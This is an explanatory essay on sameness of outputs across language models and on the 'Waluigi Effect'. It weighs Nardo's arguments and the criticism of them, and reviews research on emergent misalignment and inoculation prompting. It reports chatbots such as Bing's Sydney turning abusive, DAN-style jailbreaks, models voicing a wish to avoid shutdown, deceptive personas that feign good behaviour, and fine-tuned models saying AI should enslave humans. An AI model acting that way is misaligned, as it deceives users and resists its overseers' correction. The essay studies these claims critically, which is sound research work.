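### Sameness across models

In the largest of these studies, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models and reported 25 in detail. They generated 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, at temperature 1. They then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

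Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly called it a river. Jiang and colleagues also described a second, smaller group of answers that called it a weaver.

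Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed how much of this is a real lack of ideas. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected answers from people, which are needed to know how much similarity is normal.

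The time example held up only partly. Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers from 43 models, which Jiang's team had shared with them. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, so the answers clustered heavily around one idea, with many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

*Artificial Hivemind* does not cite janus, and it does not establish why models resemble each other. The cause might be that they learned from the same internet text, that developers train assistants in similar ways, or that some models learned from others' output. Jiang and colleagues planned to test base models next, which would help distinguish the first explanation from the others.

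*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found no built-in tendency toward collapse in supervised fine-tuning, the method used to train text-davinci-002. Depending on the model and the dataset, a model's output could be less or more varied than its target data, and fine-tuning could correct either mismatch. The collapse in text-davinci-002 therefore more likely came from the narrow set of top-rated answers that OpenAI chose, though outsiders can't check this without the training data.

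## The Waluigi Effect: does training a trait make its opposite easier to elicit?

Janus had reported that further training could make a model favor a few answers. Nardo claimed that after developers train a model to have a desirable property *P*, "it's easier to elicit the chatbot into satisfying the exact opposite" of *P*. Nardo used "luigi" for a character that really has *P*, and "waluigi" for one that has the opposite property but may pretend to have *P*.

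The Waluigi Effect, in the sense used here, is the claim that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit than it was before training. Two weaker claims often go by the same name. One is that models can play villains, which already follows from "Simulators" and is true of a base model that nobody has trained to be nice. The other is that chatbots drift in long conversations, but drift can go in any direction and may only mean that the opening instructions have lost their influence. Many people on LessWrong came to use the term for any chatbot that a user can easily switch to an opposite personality, whether or not training made the switch easier.

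### Where the name came from

The idea is slightly older than the name. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)* reproduces a tweet of 8 February 2023 in which janus discussed DAN, a rule-breaking persona that users had devised for ChatGPT. Janus thought DAN differed from a base model, which can also write anything, because contempt for ChatGPT's restrictions defined the character. Janus called this "enantiodromia", Carl Jung's term for the tendency of things to turn into their opposites. On 18 February janus added that forcing a character to be extremely one-sided often invokes "an opposing shadow", especially if the restrictions are in the prompt, where the model can use them as part of the story.

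The earliest known use of "Waluigi Effect" came two days later from another Twitter account, @kartographien. Its definition matches the one in Nardo's post almost word for word, except that it mentions only RLHF. Janus took up the name the same day. The archived, half-joking wiki profile *Janus* lists both the name and Nardo's post among things people wrongly credit to janus.

The post spread quickly. One tweet that included it got over 1,000 likes in three days, and by 8 March a Twitter user had begged people to stop tweeting about "that article". In May, Fortune (2023) explained the effect to business readers, but guessed that Superman's mirror-image villain Bizarro had inspired it. It also broadened the claim into a general warning that the more information people entrust to AI, the more likely an algorithm is to distort it. By July 2024 the name had reached the art world, where Yalcinkaya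 (2024) covered *Waluigi's Purgatory*, a work by dmstfctn about AI that disobeys its trainers.

### Three arguments

Nardo first argues that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum with a banner forbidding some topic probably has more posts about that topic than a forum with no banner. A model trained on such text may therefore treat a rule as evidence that somebody will break it. One commenter applied this to Bing's chatbot, internally named Sydney, whose hidden instructions said it could not discuss life, sentience or emotions. The commenter asked what people had expected from a character that needed so many constraints.

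This is plausible for rules in a prompt. But it depends on the kind of text, since people on a financial advice forum mostly follow the rules. It is also less convincing for training, which changes the model's weights without leaving a written rule in the context window.

The second argument is that an opposite takes little extra information to specify once the trait is in place. Nardo wrote this as *K*(waluigi | luigi) ≪ *K*(waluigi), where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The left side is the extra length needed when the luigi is already given. Nardo suspected that a better measure for language models was −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability a model gives to a character. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a 20-bit character has a probability of about one in a million. It might take many bits to describe a patriotic Englishman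 who hates croissants and eats only bacon and eggs, but only a few more to make him a secret croissant lover.

Even if the inequality is true, the claim about training doesn't follow, because training can also add obstacles. Suppose that eliciting a certain waluigi took 20 bits before training and takes only 2 once the luigi is in place. If the same training also made the model refuse such requests, and getting past the refusal takes 25 bits, the total has risen from 20 to 27. One LessWrong contributor pointed out that Nardo's formula left out these extra bits. The contributor also argued that training can save few bits on simple traits, since a base model already has the concept "unkind". Many traits also have no exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a nihilist, and "speaks English" has no obvious opposite.

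The third argument comes from fiction, where heroes have villains and some apparent heroes turn out to be villains. Nardo imagined a novel that opens with Alice telling Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob eagerly agreeing. A reader might suspect that Bob is pretending because he lives under a tyranny, and that he will later lead an uprising against it. A model that has learned from novels should give this plot some probability, so its Bob is a mixture of sincere and pretending characters.

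Praising the character more doesn't solve the problem. If a prompt gives Jane an IQ of 9,000, the text looks like bad fiction, in which supposed geniuses often say stupid things. Adding a statement that the story is true doesn't help either, because the model can treat that statement as part of the fiction. Nardo described this using the philosopher Jacques Derrida's phrase that there is no "outside-text".

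### Are waluigis attractors?

Nardo also conjectured that waluigis are attractors, so that a conversation is much more likely to fall into one than to get out. This is because a single rude reply, which only a waluigi would give, can eliminate the luigi for good, while a polite reply can't rule out a waluigi who is pretending. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation would eventually collapse into a waluigi.

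Commenters found a mistake in this argument. Suppose that a luigi always says A, a waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and the model starts by giving each a 50% chance. The luigi is twice as likely to say A, so each A doubles the odds in its favor. After ten A's, the waluigi's probability is 1/(2¹⁰ + 1), or 1/1,025. The chance that the next letter is B keeps shrinking, and the chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50%, not 100%, because a perfect predictor's text starts with a 50% chance of being a luigi's, and a luigi never says B.

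The reply was that language models lose access to earlier outputs. If a model uses only the last ten outputs, the probability it assigns to the waluigi can never fall below 1/1,025, however long the luigi has behaved well. The chance that the next output is B therefore never falls below 1/2,050. After 10,000 outputs, the chance that no B has appeared is under 1%. If the waluigi then says only B, there will always be a B among the last ten outputs, and the model can't return to the luigi.

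The result depends mostly on this last assumption. If the waluigi instead goes on saying A half the time, ten A's in a row will eventually push the last B out of the window, and the model will again assign almost all the probability to a luigi. This takes 2,046 outputs on average, about as long as the 2,050 it takes for a B to appear in the first place. The text would be in each state roughly half the time, so forgetting alone doesn't favor waluigis. They are attractors only if a character rarely resumes the pretense after dropping it.

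A window of ten outputs is also unrealistically small. If GPT-3's window held 100 replies, 100 good ones would reduce this waluigi's probability to less than one in 10³⁰. A waluigi that slips only once in 100 replies would be harder to rule out, since its probability after 100 good ones is still about 27%. But it would be slow to reveal itself, whereas Bing's chatbot sometimes turned hostile within a few exchanges. One commenter noticed this mismatch and doubted that the context window was the whole explanation.

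Nardo accepted much of the criticism, calling the original argument "sloppy" and agreeing that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". Nardo still thought a limited window favored waluigis, but added that text could get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

### The evidence from Bing and Anthropic

Nardo's main evidence for the attractor conjecture was the Bing transcripts. In one, a user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and became abusive when corrected. Nardo observed that in these transcripts the chatbot often switched from polite to rude but never back.

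That is what the conjecture predicts, but people had shared these conversations because they went badly, and a chatbot that was briefly rude and then apologized would have attracted less attention. One commenter found the Bing examples mixed and reported informally that ChatGPT returned to its usual behavior after a single harmful answer. Nardo asked how anyone could tell that this was a luigi and not a waluigi pretending again. But if a waluigi can resume the pretense, collapse is not permanent in any way a user would notice. Nardo also cited jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules), but these show only that the opposite character can be elicited, not that training made it easier to elicit.

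Nardo's claim that RLHF makes things worse relied on *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They used language models to write large sets of test questions, then compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. On some questions, more RLHF led to worse answers, including a stronger stated desire to avoid being shut down.

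This at least compares different amounts of training, unlike the Bing transcripts. However, the wish to stay switched on is not obviously the opposite of helpfulness. An assistant might express it because it can't help anyone once it is off. The tests also measured what the assistant said when asked directly, and a waluigi that hid from human raters during RLHF would presumably have hidden its wishes here too.

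### Other objections

Some commenters thought the evidence pointed the other way, because fine-tuning seemed to have made ChatGPT harder to divert from its intended behavior, and Bing's problems might have come from poor fine-tuning. One of them added that more capable models follow unusual prompts better, so an opposite character could become easier to elicit as models improve, even if training for good behavior doesn't cause this.

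Others questioned Nardo's account of fiction. Stories also have gruff characters with good hearts and cynics who do the right thing in the end, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*, so a rude reply doesn't rule out a luigi. Nardo agreed that some luigis might be pretending to be bad, but guessed that they were rare and pointed out that a double agent is still deceptive. Another commenter noted that authors can change their characters however they like, so no character, good or bad, is guaranteed to stay the same.

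Another objection was that the effect might be temporary, because models were still filling in the assistant's character from human stories. If developers trained models on many dialogues in which the assistant stays helpful and recovers from small lapses, the models could learn that assistants don't follow the usual plots. The commenter who proposed this expected it to fix most of the problem, but thought it might also make models more self-aware. The commenter also regretted that Sydney's transcripts would now be in the training text.

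The post's section on RLHF received particular criticism. Nardo assumes that the model continues text as a story would, but some people on LessWrong believed RLHF stops models from behaving like simulators. If they were right, RLHF would remove the cause of the effect.

All these objections come from ordinary comments, since the 2023 Review appears to have produced no written assessment of the post.

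### Bad training and bad characters

One commenter proposed testing directly whether a model trained with RLHF shows more waluigi-like behavior than its base model. A good version would train copies of one base model to have a trait to different degrees, then measure how much prompting or further training it takes to produce the opposite trait. No well-known experiment has done this, and the best-known later work instead starts by training models on bad behavior.

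In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

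The control experiments suggest that the model learned something about the kind of character who would write this code. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code in the second control was just as unsafe, but the assistant was not deceiving the user by supplying it.

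In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", stood out. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples also restored good behavior.

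These results support part of Nardo's second argument. A small amount of narrow training can change a model's behavior across many subjects, and one internal feature strongly controls the change. This suggests that the difference between a good assistant and a bad one can take little information to specify. A few hundred examples are enough to reverse the change, which suggests that this is true in both directions.

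But neither study tested the Waluigi Effect itself, in which training a good trait is supposed to make its opposite easier to elicit. They showed that training a model to do one bad thing can give it a broadly bad character. The OpenAI team also produced emergent misalignment in models with no previous safety training, so a bad character can emerge without a trained luigi. To support Nardo's claim, an experiment would have to show that models with more safety training turn bad more easily.

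### A proof and a partial remedy

The most direct treatment of Nardo's claim is a mathematical one by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They describe a model as a combination of subagents, each a probability distribution over possible outputs. The combined probability of an output *o* is proportional to the product of the subagents' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight: *P*(*o*) ∝ ∏ *P*ᵢ(*o*)^*β*ᵢ, where the weights *β*ᵢ add up to one. In this framework, they prove that eliciting a benevolent persona induces an antagonistic one.

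The formula can produce an opposite in a simple case. Suppose two subagents have equal weights, and their combination gives a 50% chance each to a kind output and a hostile one. If one subagent moves to 90% kind and the combination stays the same, the other has to move to 90% hostile. The opposite appears because the combined probabilities are fixed. Training a model to be kind is supposed to change those probabilities, and then no hostile subagent is needed to balance the kind one. Such a proof also can't establish that a real network contains subagents that combine in this way.

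Lee and colleagues also prove that deliberately bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the luigi alone, at least for small changes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), published a month later, describes a somewhat similar experimental method. It trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. The model shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary training on the same examples, and the method reduced emergent misalignment.

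In a simpler test, the researchers trained a model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction asked for Spanish, the resulting model wrote capitalized English, and when it asked for capital letters, the model wrote ordinary Spanish. The training data contained no examples of either. The researchers suggest that models learn only what they don't already predict. If an instruction to write in Spanish already makes Spanish words likely, training does little to make Spanish the model's default.

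The same explanation fits the version of Betley's experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class, so that the request already accounted for the code. The unwanted trait was in the training examples from the start, and the instruction only affected how much of it the model kept, so the explanation doesn't involve a hidden opposite.
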